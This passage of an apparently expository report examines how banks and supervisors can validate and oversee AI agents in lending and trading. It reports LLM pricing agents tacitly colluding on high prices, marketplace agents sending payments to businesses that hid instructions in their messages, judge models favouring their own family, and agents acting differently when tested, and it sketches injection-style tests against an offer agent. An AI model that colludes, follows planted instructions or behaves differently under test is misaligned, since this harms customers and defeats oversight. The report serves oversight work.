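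The technical standards for interactions between different firms' agents date from 2025. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, now hosted by the Linux Foundation, lets an agent publish a card that lists its skills and how to connect to it. The protocol is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal logic. This protects suppliers' secrets, but a bank dealing with another firm's agent gets a self-description instead of test results.

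Other protocols cover payment. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as published in September 2025, a customer signs a "mandate" that either approves an exact purchase or sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for an agent to buy later. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests so that a merchant can check who sent them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe passes the merchant a payment token limited to that merchant and a set amount. These protocols describe how to establish permission, but they don't test whether an agent uses it well.

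### How well agents represent their owners

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this with real people and low stakes. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes talking to Claude about their tastes. Agents then traded the books on their behalf. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about their owners. Anthropic also reran the markets dozens of times and found that an agent's foundation model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

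A borrower may forget to tell its agent that it wants to repay early. The agent could then accept a cheap loan with a heavy early-repayment charge. The bank would record a valid acceptance and learn of the problem from a complaint a year later. An applicant whose agent uses a stronger foundation model might also get a better rate than an equally creditworthy applicant. The bank would see this only if it compared rates across applicants.

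Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a larger, fully simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search tool gave them the right businesses to choose from. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better one. In tests of manipulation, some models sent all their payments to businesses that hid instructions in their messages, while others resisted.

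The models are more than a year old, and newer models may not have exactly these weaknesses. But the bias towards first offers shows how a bank could misread its results. If customers' agents accept whatever offer arrives first, an agent that makes offers faster will win the bank more loans even if its terms are worse, and managers may conclude that customers like the terms.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

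A bank's offer agent also competes with other banks' agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, most recently updated in August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether such agents would keep prices high without being told to.

In the main experiment, two firms sold competing products, and each left its pricing to a separate GPT-4 agent. The agents could not communicate. In each period, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It also received up to 100 periods of market history and the plans it had written in the previous period. The instructions set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention colluding or punishing a competitor. There were two versions of the instructions, each used in 21 runs of 300 periods.

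The market's demand formula shows why high prices are tempting but hard to sustain. These profits follow from the formula and a production cost of 1 per unit.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 1.93 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.65 (undercutting) | 1.93 (monopoly) | 41.2 | 19.5 |

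At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. If both charge the monopoly price, A can earn about 7.5 more for one period by undercutting B. But if B retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, A earns 11.4 less in every later period. A firm that expects retaliation therefore has a reason to keep its price high, even if the firms have no agreement.

The agents reached prices above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. The version that repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit brought profits close to the monopoly level. The other version mentioned that a lower price could increase sales and led to lower prices. Few validators would think to treat this difference in wording as a competition risk.

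To find the cause, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agents set substantially higher prices from the same starting point, so reasoning about avoiding a price war was part of the cause. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, with firms that used different kinds of pricing agent, and with random noise in the market.

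*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) replicated the design more cheaply with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

Garra also tested remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices brought them close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect. A bank can add a warning to its own offer agent but has no control over how many competitors it has.

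Something similar can happen in trading. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which speculators have private information about an asset. A large order reveals some of that information and moves the price against the trader. The speculators therefore earn more as a group if they all keep their orders small, although each could gain by trading more. When the speculators were programs that learn by trial and error, they sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent.

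They found two mechanisms. In the first, which requires little random trading and enough investors who ignore information, the programs can infer one another's behaviour from the price. They trade cautiously until a price movement suggests that one of them has stopped doing so, then punish it by trading aggressively. In the second, a program abandons aggressive trading after some unlucky losses and never tests it properly again. A validator at one firm might well regard this as caution and approve it.

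Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" for behaviour that involves no secret agreement. Whether there was an agreement affects who has broken the law, but borrowers would pay the same high rate either way. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who has already warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

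Business lending differs from these experiments in ways that should make high prices harder to sustain. Many banks compete, borrowers differ, and a lender seldom sees a competitor's offer. The programs in the trading study also need long training, which may be impractical for a firm in a live market. But applicants' agents that collect quotes and reveal them while negotiating would make competitors' rates easier to see. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that firms using AI to set prices have increased their markups faster, but better pricing could explain that without collusion.

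### Trading agents and herding

Herding means following other people's trades instead of one's own information. In several experiments, language models herded less than people. In one laboratory game, each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees the previous trades. Language models relied mostly on their hints, and did so more than the human subjects economists had tested earlier. But in a version of the game where following others was the profitable choice, instructing the models to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

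*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) similarly found that language-model traders kept prices near an asset's fundamental value and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated stock market were told how many others used each trading style. Only one of four models, Qwen, showed a significant tendency to switch to the majority's style (p = 0.04). With four models tested, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

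Less herding does not guarantee a calmer market, because agents that ignore one another can still sell at the same moment if they interpret the same news in the same way. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that a mixture of models may not prevent this. Its simulated market had five agents from each of three model families. Adding explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs raised the Mistral agents' trading rate from 14.0% of opportunities to 74.7%. Their share of the orders after the announcement rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were only a third of the agents.

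A supervisor who counted the models firms had installed would therefore have overestimated the variety among active traders. Li and Bandyopadhyay did not estimate the effect on price accuracy in the experiments. Like the other simulations, theirs is much smaller and simpler than a real market, where a fall in prices can force an indebted investor to sell regardless of what it believes.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

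The best evidence from a real market predates language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

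That trading increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Suppose, as a simplification, that each contract sold leads to *n* contracts of trading in that minute, including the first sale. The program then sells another 0.09*n* contracts in the next minute. At *n* = 5, each initial sale eventually leads to total sales by the program of about 1.8 contracts, including the first. Above *n* = 11, sales grow every minute until the order is complete or somebody intervenes.

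The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Share trading took longer to settle. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from what the securities had been worth shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

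The fund company's validators could have caught part of this. Without any information about other firms, they could have noticed that the program had no price limit and asked what would happen if volume rose for reasons unrelated to demand. But replaying past market data probably wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the recorded volume would not have responded to the program's sales.

Validators at the other firms had even less chance of spotting the problem. Many trading firms had programs that paused when prices moved too sharply. Each pause was a sensible control that worked as designed, but together they removed buyers from the market when buyers were most needed. Testing each pause more thoroughly would have confirmed that it worked without revealing this combined effect.

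The reconstruction remains disputed. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader with placing deceptive orders in the same futures market on the day of the crash. The regulators' report had not mentioned these orders. The trader pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is uncertain.

### What the bank can do alone

In the lending example, the bank should start by finding out who it is dealing with. This involves three questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

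| Question | Evidence the bank can ask for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A signed request, checked against the provider's published key | The agent may be unreliable |
| Whom does it represent? | A link to a customer whose identity the bank has verified | A thief may control the customer's account |
| What may it agree to? | Limits signed by the customer, with an expiry date | The agent may have misunderstood the customer |

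A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one word has changed. The signature proves where the message came from, but not that it is true. Visa's latest wallet for agents already uses payment credentials to verify them, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). A card credential shows that somebody may spend money, but the bank would need separate evidence that an agent may commit a company to a loan.

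The next control limits what an outside agent can trigger. Ordinary software can calculate the rate from verified facts and keep it fixed for 30 days, so twenty rewordings of the same application would produce one rate. If some variation must remain, a limit of three quotes per firm reduces the expected gain from shopping around to 0.21 percentage points, from 0.47. The limit has to apply to the verified firm because an applicant can open new sessions or use several agents.

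A limit on quotes only slows the search for a cut-off. The bank can make that search less useful by getting the revenue figure from bank statements or a direct data feed instead of from the agent. It cannot keep its reasons for rejection entirely secret, because American lenders generally have to give rejected small businesses the reasons or tell them how to request them. Near-identical applications from different firms are a sign that somebody is probing the system with several identities.

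The simulated applicants in the workflow tests should include honest, careless and hostile agents built on several foundation models, and each should be able to try repeatedly and learn from the answers. A whole negotiation or campaign of probing counts as one trial, so even if 300 campaigns produce no improper offer, the 95% upper bound on the campaigns' success rate is still about 1%. A new foundation model could suddenly make real applicants' agents more capable than the simulated ones.

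To look for unintended price coordination, the bank can run its offer agent against copies of itself and against agents with other instructions. It can then compare the resulting rates with those from a simple pricing rule that covers costs and a normal profit. If a small change in the wording of the instructions raises rates by half a percentage point, the bank should be able to explain why. Before launch, this test can reveal a tendency to coordinate prices, but it cannot establish how competitors' real agents behave.

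Caps on exposure protect the bank when other controls fail. Suppose it makes 400 loans a day of $100,000 each, and 60% of borrowers use the same agent. If a faulty update makes that agent overstate revenue, up to 240 loans a day, worth $24 million, could be based on wrong figures. The bank could limit loans to 50 a day per agent provider, after which employees check a sample before more money goes out. At most $5 million would then be at risk before the first check. But the limit would inconvenience that agent's users even on normal days, so the bank may prefer to tighten it only after an unannounced change in the agent's behaviour.

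Finally, the bank needs records for disputes. Suppose a borrower complains that its agent accepted a rate of 9.5% when it was authorized to accept at most 9%. The bank can check this if it has kept the signed limits and the timestamped offer and acceptance. If the signed limit was 9%, the bank's own software should have refused the deal. If it was 10%, the dispute is between the borrower and its agent's provider. Without the limits, the bank can show only that two programs agreed. The law may not settle who pays, since Breeden lists liability for erroneous and fraudulent agent transactions among the open issues for regulators and industry.

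The bank can also refuse to deal with an agent, which is the closest it can come to retiring one. The bank would lose business if the agent is popular, and the agent could still deal with every other bank.

### What only supervisors and market operators can do

No bank can detect coordinated pricing from its own data, because it needs competitors' rates to tell an inflated price from one that reflects a rise in everyone's costs. Banks cannot safely solve this by sharing information about their pricing agents. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that even public disclosure about a pricing algorithm could look like collusion. A supervisor can collect every bank's rates, agent instructions and foundation-model versions, and check whether rates change when the instructions or model versions do.

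Trading needs cross-firm data too. After the flash crash, regulators took nearly five months to publish their full reconstruction. The SEC later ordered the exchanges to build a common record of orders and trades. For agents, such a record would also have to show which foundation model was used to generate each order, because otherwise a supervisor could not tell a shared weakness from a coincidence.

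Supervisors can also run joint stress tests. Suppose ten banks each plan to sell $1 billion of bonds in a crisis, and the market can absorb $3 billion without a large fall in price. Each plan is sound alone, but together the banks would sell $10 billion, more than three times what the market can absorb. In a joint test, the supervisor collects the planned sales, calculates the new price and asks every bank what it would do next. The Bank of England has run such multi-round exercises with people, and Breeden said AI makes them more important.

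It is now trying the method on agents. The Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, puts language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market. The central banks want to compare them with rule-based traders, find what makes their behaviour correlated and test interventions. They launched the project in June and have not yet reported results. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, the work could also explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. That would mean designing a trading agent to give up some profit for market stability, which a firm has little reason to do unless its competitors must as well.

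Market operators can stop trading for everyone. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. The five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a brief halt can help when programs are reacting to one another. Business lending has no exchange to halt it, but a payment network could suspend a faulty agent's credentials everywhere, which no single bank can do. A mistaken suspension would cut off all the agent's customers.

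Nagaraj and Lee argue for preventing irreversible harm, and they extend the argument to circuit breakers, which cannot lower the chance of an event that happens before any control can react. This limitation applies more to instant payments than to exchange trades, which the exchange may be able to cancel. They also show that each firm will spend too little on prevention when others bear part of the damage from its failure. Their remedy is to limit the whole system's dependence on any single foundation model, a decision no individual bank can make for the others.

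Most official proposals are at an early stage. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and pointed to its simulations and scenario analysis (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). By the end of June, Seers (2026) described Breeden's speech as a potential shift after years of the central bank insisting that existing rules were enough. The Bank is also considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. In October, Anand and colleagues reported that British and euro-area supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

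The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on individual firms. In June it proposed 12 sound practices for adopting AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026), and the final version in October also had 12, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The practices include risk assessment, performance management and human oversight. They are not a binding standard (Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026), and the Board did not write them for the risks of the most advanced models. In November the Board made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

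## Organising effective challenge

Supervisors can compare rates across banks, and exchanges can halt trading, but only people inside the bank can stop the lending workflow from launching with a known fault. They need the competence, incentives and influence that the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for in 2011. All three are harder to secure for a workflow built from several vendors' agents than for a scorecard.

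### Competence

One statistician with lending experience can challenge a scorecard, but challenging the lending workflow takes at least three kinds of expertise. A credit specialist knows to compare a firm's debt with one year's revenue. A security specialist knows that an agent may treat text in an applicant's email as an instruction. A specialist in testing language models knows how many runs it takes to tell a real fault from chance, and that an agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

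A bank can employ all three and still miss faults if each reviews only one part. In the account-change fraud, the security specialist may notice that an email can alter the customer database without knowing that the payment agent will send money to the new account the next morning. Payments staff know that a late change of account is suspicious, but may not know that an email can cause one. A simple remedy is for the specialists to follow the same few applications together from upload to payment, reading every message and tool call.

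Vendor B's engineers know the credit agent better than anyone at the bank. The 2011 text treats a model's developer as an important source of information, but not an objective one. It allows banks to hire outside validators, provided someone at the bank can understand and evaluate their work. A bank that pays a security firm to attack its agents still needs an employee who can judge whether the attacks tested the agents well.

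### Incentives after the contract is signed

Suppose the credit agent would save $4 million in staff time over three years and cost $3 million, and validators find a fault with expected losses of $2 million. Before the bank signs the contract, buying the agent would leave it $1 million worse off. After it has signed a contract it cannot leave, it owes Vendor B the $3 million regardless, and launching the agent is worth $2 million more than abandoning it. On the same evidence, a sensible manager would reject the agent before signing and launch it afterwards, even if nobody put pressure on the validators. But validators who expect a launch whatever they find have less reason to look hard for faults.

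The bank can avoid this by testing the agent before signing the contract, or by negotiating the right to leave without penalty if the agent fails validation.

The bank also cannot rely on the business to report errors that work in the business's favour. The agencies warned in 2011 that model users are less likely to question a result that gives them an advantage. The "revenue" error increases approvals, so it would help a lending manager meet a volume target before the extra defaults appeared.

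### Validator independence in the two texts

Under both the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) and its 2026 replacement (SR 26-2), validators should be independent, expert and influential. The newer text has less detail on how to achieve this.

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should validate | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in its approval | People with enough independence to stay objective |
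| How to judge the arrangement | By actions and outcomes, though separate reporting lines can help | By the rigour of the review instead of the organisation chart |
| Incentives | Tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their work | Deal with conflicts of interest, such as those between development and validation groups |
| Powers | Explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings; control staff can restrict a model's use | Enough standing and influence to bring about change |
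| Internal audit | Assesses the whole framework, including validators' objectivity and standing | Evaluates the practices, where audit is part of them |

The change is easy to overstate, because the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence "is not an end in itself". They also let developers do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC kept the aim but dropped most of the specifics. A validator in a dispute with a business unit can no longer cite current guidance that gives control staff the authority to restrict a model. A bank has to write its own rules for agents anyway, and the 2011 text is the better template for them.

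Agents also make it easier for validators to lose their independence. A validator cannot quickly refit a scorecard, but can rewrite a poor instruction in the credit agent in five minutes. Doing so makes the validator one of the agent's developers, so somebody else should test the new wording.

### Influence

Nagaraj and Lee interpret influence as the authority to block deployment. Validators also need smaller powers, because blocking the whole workflow stops all lending and they may hesitate to do that over a moderate fault. They could cap the payment agent at $50,000 per loan, or remove its permission to pay into an account that changed after approval. The bank usually cannot alter a vendor's agent or foundation model X, but it controls the agent's logins and permissions. A validator's decision should change these directly, so that it does not depend on the engineers who are trying to launch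 the workflow.

The 2011 text suggests judging validation's influence by whether it has led the bank to change models or their use. Suppose validators have reviewed 40 agents and their reviews have led to no changes. If one agent in ten needed a change, a fair sample of 40 would have only a 1.5% chance of containing none that did (0.9^40). The bank's agents may be unusually good, but more likely the validators missed problems or could not get them fixed.

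Some decisions are too broad for validators to make. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that the finance department set the limit on financial losses and the privacy office set the limit on exposed data. Neither can then accept more exposure of customer records in return for smaller losses. Nagaraj and Lee would leave that trade-off to a bank-wide risk committee or the board.

### Who answers for the joint outcome

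If an examiner asked who was responsible for the "revenue" error, the owners and validators of the document agent and the credit agent could all show that they had done their jobs. Nobody had been assigned to check whether the two agents' specifications were compatible.

The Santander paper *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* calls this a responsibility gap. It cites a proof that checking a decision process for such gaps is intractable in general, and concludes that banks should assign named people to outcomes instead. Staff could check five agents by hand, so the proof matters little at that scale. The better reason to name somebody in advance is that, after a failure, the agents' owners could argue for weeks over who is responsible while the workflow keeps making bad loans.

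In the lending example, the executive accountable for the loans should be the workflow owner and pay for repairs that no agent's owner will take on. The workflow validator should come from the model risk team, have help from security and language-model testers, and have the authority to suspend the workflow.

| Failure | Who answers for it | Who should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent misreads a deposit | Document agent's owner | Document agent's validator |
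| Credit agent's login can edit customer records | Credit agent's owner | Credit agent's validator |
| Credit agent treats 18 months of deposits as yearly revenue | Workflow owner | Workflow validator |
| Payment agent pays into an account that a fraudster changed through the offer agent | Workflow owner | Workflow validator |
| One group receives too few loans although every agent passes its own fairness check | Workflow owner | Workflow validator |

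By default, the workflow owner answers for a failure if every agent met its specification. This gives the owner a reason to look for mismatches before launch.

These roles add a layer of management without adding knowledge if the workflow validator only reads the five agents' validation reports and signs a sixth. The extra layer could even do harm if the agents' validators relax because somebody else will check. Suppose they normally catch 90% of faults and the workflow validator catches half of the rest, leaving 5%. If their catch rate falls to 80%, 10% of faults remain, as many as with no workflow validator.

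A workflow validator is worth having if they run the agents together and read the messages between them, which nobody testing a single agent needs to do. The bank can check whether the role adds anything by planting faults in the handovers and counting only the workflow validator's findings that appear in none of the five single-agent reports. If several reviews produce no such findings, the bank should change the tests or abolish the role.

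### Adversarial testing

A document review might show that the offer agent's instructions forbid changing a payment account without confirmation. A tester can check whether the agent obeys by emailing it, claiming that the firm has changed banks, and seeing whether the account number in the database changes. Such attacks are good at revealing permissions broader than those documented and rules that exist only in an agent's instructions. They are less useful for finding a missing contract clause. They can also miss the "revenue" error, which needs no attacker, so testers should also simulate honest mistakes.

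Testers look for the kinds of attack that the bank rewards. Suppose one tester finds an attack that would steal $5 million but takes experts three months. The bank expects it to succeed once every 50 years, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Another tester finds that applicants can raise their loan offers by removing the dates from a bank statement, which takes ten minutes and costs the bank an average of $4,000. If 200 applicants a year do this, the bank loses $800,000. A prize for the attack with the largest single loss would go to the first tester, and other testers would learn to ignore small, easy attacks like the second, even when they lose the bank more money each year.

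Nagaraj and Lee make the same argument with a model in which an attacker sees the bank's controls and then chooses a way around them. Attacks differ in the effort, skill and risk of detection they involve. They conclude that testers should look for easy, low-risk attacks that combine several moderate weaknesses. Their numerical example gives only partial support, because they exclude a coordinated campaign from the main calculation as too difficult or risky for the attacker. The example does show that preparing for a single worst case would be a mistake, because more frequent attacks strained the data and compliance limits most, while a higher chance of catastrophe strained the financial limit most.

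A bank could therefore score findings by expected yearly loss and reward testers for each distinct weakness they find. Estimates of how many people will try an attack will be rough, but even a rough one would have put the bank statement first in this example.

### Agents as validators

Validating AI agents takes so many hours that banks will want agents to do some of the work. To find out whether this helps, a bank needs the right comparison. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, a paper from November 2026, distinguishes three ways of working. In the first, validators work much as they do today. In the second, they have digitised evidence and a fixed set of automatic tests, but no language model. The third keeps the second's setup and adds an agent for one task.

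Suppose a validation takes 100 hours the first way, 60 the second and 55 the third. Comparing the first with the last suggests that the agent saves 45 hours. In fact 40 of those hours come from ordinary automation, and the agent saves five. The paper gives a formula for the hours an agent must save per validation to pay for itself:

break-even hours = (*C*/*N* + *c*)/*r*

Here *C* is the agent's fixed cost, *N* the number of validations, *c* the extra non-labour cost of each validation, and *r* the hourly cost of staff time. With *C* = $100,000, *N* = 20, *c* = $100 and *r* = $150, the answer is 34 hours. The bank would buy the agent based on the 45-hour figure, but would lose money if the five-hour figure were correct.

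The same mistake can make an agent look good at finding faults. The paper has a test set of six versions of an invented scorecard, with five planted faults. Fixed tests detect three of these, including a misplaced cut-off that gives a firm exactly on the boundary the wrong score. The tests miss a developer's claim that the scorecard's predictions are accurate, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults instead of the expected 20. A program that only repeats the tests' findings scores three out of five but adds nothing to them. When the tests were extended to detect the inaccurate predictions, the program's score rose to four without any change to the program.

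The paper's scoring method therefore credits an agent only with faults that the fixed tests do not report, and penalises false alarms and unnecessary requests. The paper would also bar agents from waiving tests or approving models. But it contains no results from an agent. The five "validators" scored were scripted, and four were deliberately flawed, so the results show that the scoring method can distinguish between them. The planned pilot has 12 independent sets of cases, so even if an agent made no serious error on any set, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%.

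Real agents have done this kind of work, but without that comparison. In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), who worked at the card company Discover, built one crew of agents to develop credit and fraud models and another to validate them. The validation crew checked documents, rebuilt each model and tested it on distorted data. On a loan dataset, the distortion cut the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 79.1%. This is a useful warning, but a script could have run the same test.

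The validation crew was also not very independent. Its lead agent was "a replica" of the agent that judged the development crew's work, with added expertise in model risk. The two crews used some of the same language models. A person assigned the tasks, and Okpala and colleagues checked every output by hand. They did not compare the crew with ordinary validation or report how many errors the agents missed before the manual check.

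A result from Okpala and colleagues shows what an agent could overlook. Their model of card approvals scored about 99.9% on several measures, and its five most important inputs included phone ownership, family size and job title. It scored almost as well on distorted data, which they took as a sign that it had captured the patterns well. An experienced credit validator would be suspicious, because facts like these rarely predict repayment so precisely, and would first check whether information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs.

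### Language models judging their own kind

If the credit agent and the agent that validates it run on the same foundation model, the validator may be too lenient. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families make 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than other judges did.

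A judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing how different judges rated the same family. With a simpler measure, Qwen models looked strongly biased and Yi models not at all, but with the corrected measure they were equally biased. The order of the answers was a bigger problem. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, more than the 50% expected if the judges had chosen at random. The models were all older open ones, so current models may do better.

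Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to reduce a model's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a partial explanation: a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer. It corrects for this by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

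For a bank, both explanations mean that X may approve X's mistakes. The remedy depends on the explanation, since a more capable judge would help with a lack of ability but not necessarily with favouritism. Whichever model does the checking, the bank should ask it questions with checkable answers, such as "How many months do these deposits cover?" rather than "Is this a good summary?"

### What human reviewers can check

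Banks often rely on a person to catch what the agents miss. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

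These people rejected the AI's advice 45% of the time. Such a high rejection rate doesn't show a bank that its reviewers are doing their job, because they may be rejecting the advice in the wrong cases. Bias is also hard to see in a single application, so reviewers who work case by case need somebody else to compare results across groups.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias, but four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake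 in the answer. Experienced underwriters may therefore do better than the worst results suggest, if they have enough time.

One reviewer checking 1,000 applications in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each, too little to read a bank statement. At 15 minutes each, the reviewer can check 32. Suppose the workflow misreads bank statements in 20 applications a day. A random sample of 32 a day has a 48% chance of including at least one of them on the first day, and a 96% chance over a five-day week. By the end of the week, about 100 misread applications will have gone through.

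*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of review according to the stakes. A person approves individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable customers, monitors exceptions among the others, and reviews overall results. In the lending workflow, a reviewer might spend half the day on large loans and on applications where a simple program's revenue figure differs from the agents' figure. The reviewer could spend the other half on a random sample, to find problems that nobody thought to program a check for.

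Underwriters who only review agents may also gradually lose the ability to review them. The Santander researchers argue that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. They cite older research on automation but do not measure the loss themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites more recent work in which people who received fluent help from language models felt they understood a lot but learned the least. New underwriters who have never worked without an agent may therefore be a bigger worry than experienced ones.

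The Santander researchers recommend measuring reviewers' skill before the bank introduces the agents, then requiring regular practice and recertification. Some of the practice can be part of the daily review. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, so the bank could hide the credit agent's recommendation until the underwriter has recorded a decision. Planted errors give only a rough measure of an underwriter's skill. If an underwriter catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so the bank should collect several months of results before it decides that the person needs retraining.

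## Monitoring, changing and stopping agents in use

One reviewer can check only 32 of the day's 1,000 applications, so the bank needs software to watch the rest. A scorecard needs much less monitoring. A bank might compare predicted with actual defaults once a quarter, because loans take months to go bad and the scorecard stays the same in the meantime. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC let the frequency of monitoring reports depend on the kind of model, how soon new data arrive and how much the model matters. The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no minimum frequency.

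If a scorecard deteriorates, the bank can refit it or apply an overlay (a manual adjustment to its output). For example, it could take 10 points off every score while it builds a replacement. But an overlay cannot change a payment that an agent has already made.

An agent can also change between two quarterly reports. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), most asset managers use governance frameworks designed for trading systems with fixed rules, but some agentic systems change how they make decisions while in use. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) points out that an agent can keep all its authorisations and still become unsafe because of a model update, a gradual change in its instructions or manipulation by an outsider.

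### Records of actions, handovers and permissions

Narayanan and Nagaraj want the bank to log every run of every agent. Each entry would contain the time, a fingerprint of the input, the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned, the action and the output. Nobody should be able to edit the log, and the model risk team should be able to read it without asking the business unit. They suggest keeping the log for as long as the bank keeps other model risk records, typically about seven years.

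With such a log, the bank can reconstruct what one agent did. To reconstruct what five agents did together, it also has to record what passed between them and what each was allowed to do at the time, all under one case number.

| Record | What it would contain for the "revenue" error |
|---|---|
| Action | The credit agent entered $450,000 in the scorecard as yearly revenue |
| Handover | The exact summary that the credit agent read, which gave no dates |
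| Permission | What the credit agent could read and change that day, and any attempts that the database refused |
| Version | The foundation model, instructions and tools behind each step |
| Outcome | The approval, the amount paid and the later repayments |

An investigator with only the first record would see a wrong figure in the scorecard and probably blame the credit agent. With the handover record as well, the investigator could trace the error to the missing dates.

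*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* assumes that every important action passes through a checkpoint that can record it and refuse it. A payment made with a login that bypasses the checkpoint would be invisible to every monitor. The bank can check for such payments by comparing the checkpoint's log with a count that the agents do not produce. If the log contains 400 payments and the payment system processed 403, somebody has to trace the three missing from the log.

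Some useful monitors are simple. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* cites a laboratory exercise in which agents got stuck in loops that lasted nine days. A limit on the number of steps per case would have stopped them early.

Other problems are visible only in a population-level monitor, which is a measure computed from the joint decisions of many agents. For the lending workflow, such monitors could track completed loans by group, the share of lending that goes to each industry, and the number of payment accounts changed after approval. In the Santander credit simulation, only a monitor of this kind could detect the growing gap in approval rates. The Santander researchers would also count how often agents reach the limits of their authority, since repeated attempts to exceed them may come before a violation.

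### Comparing observed with expected behaviour

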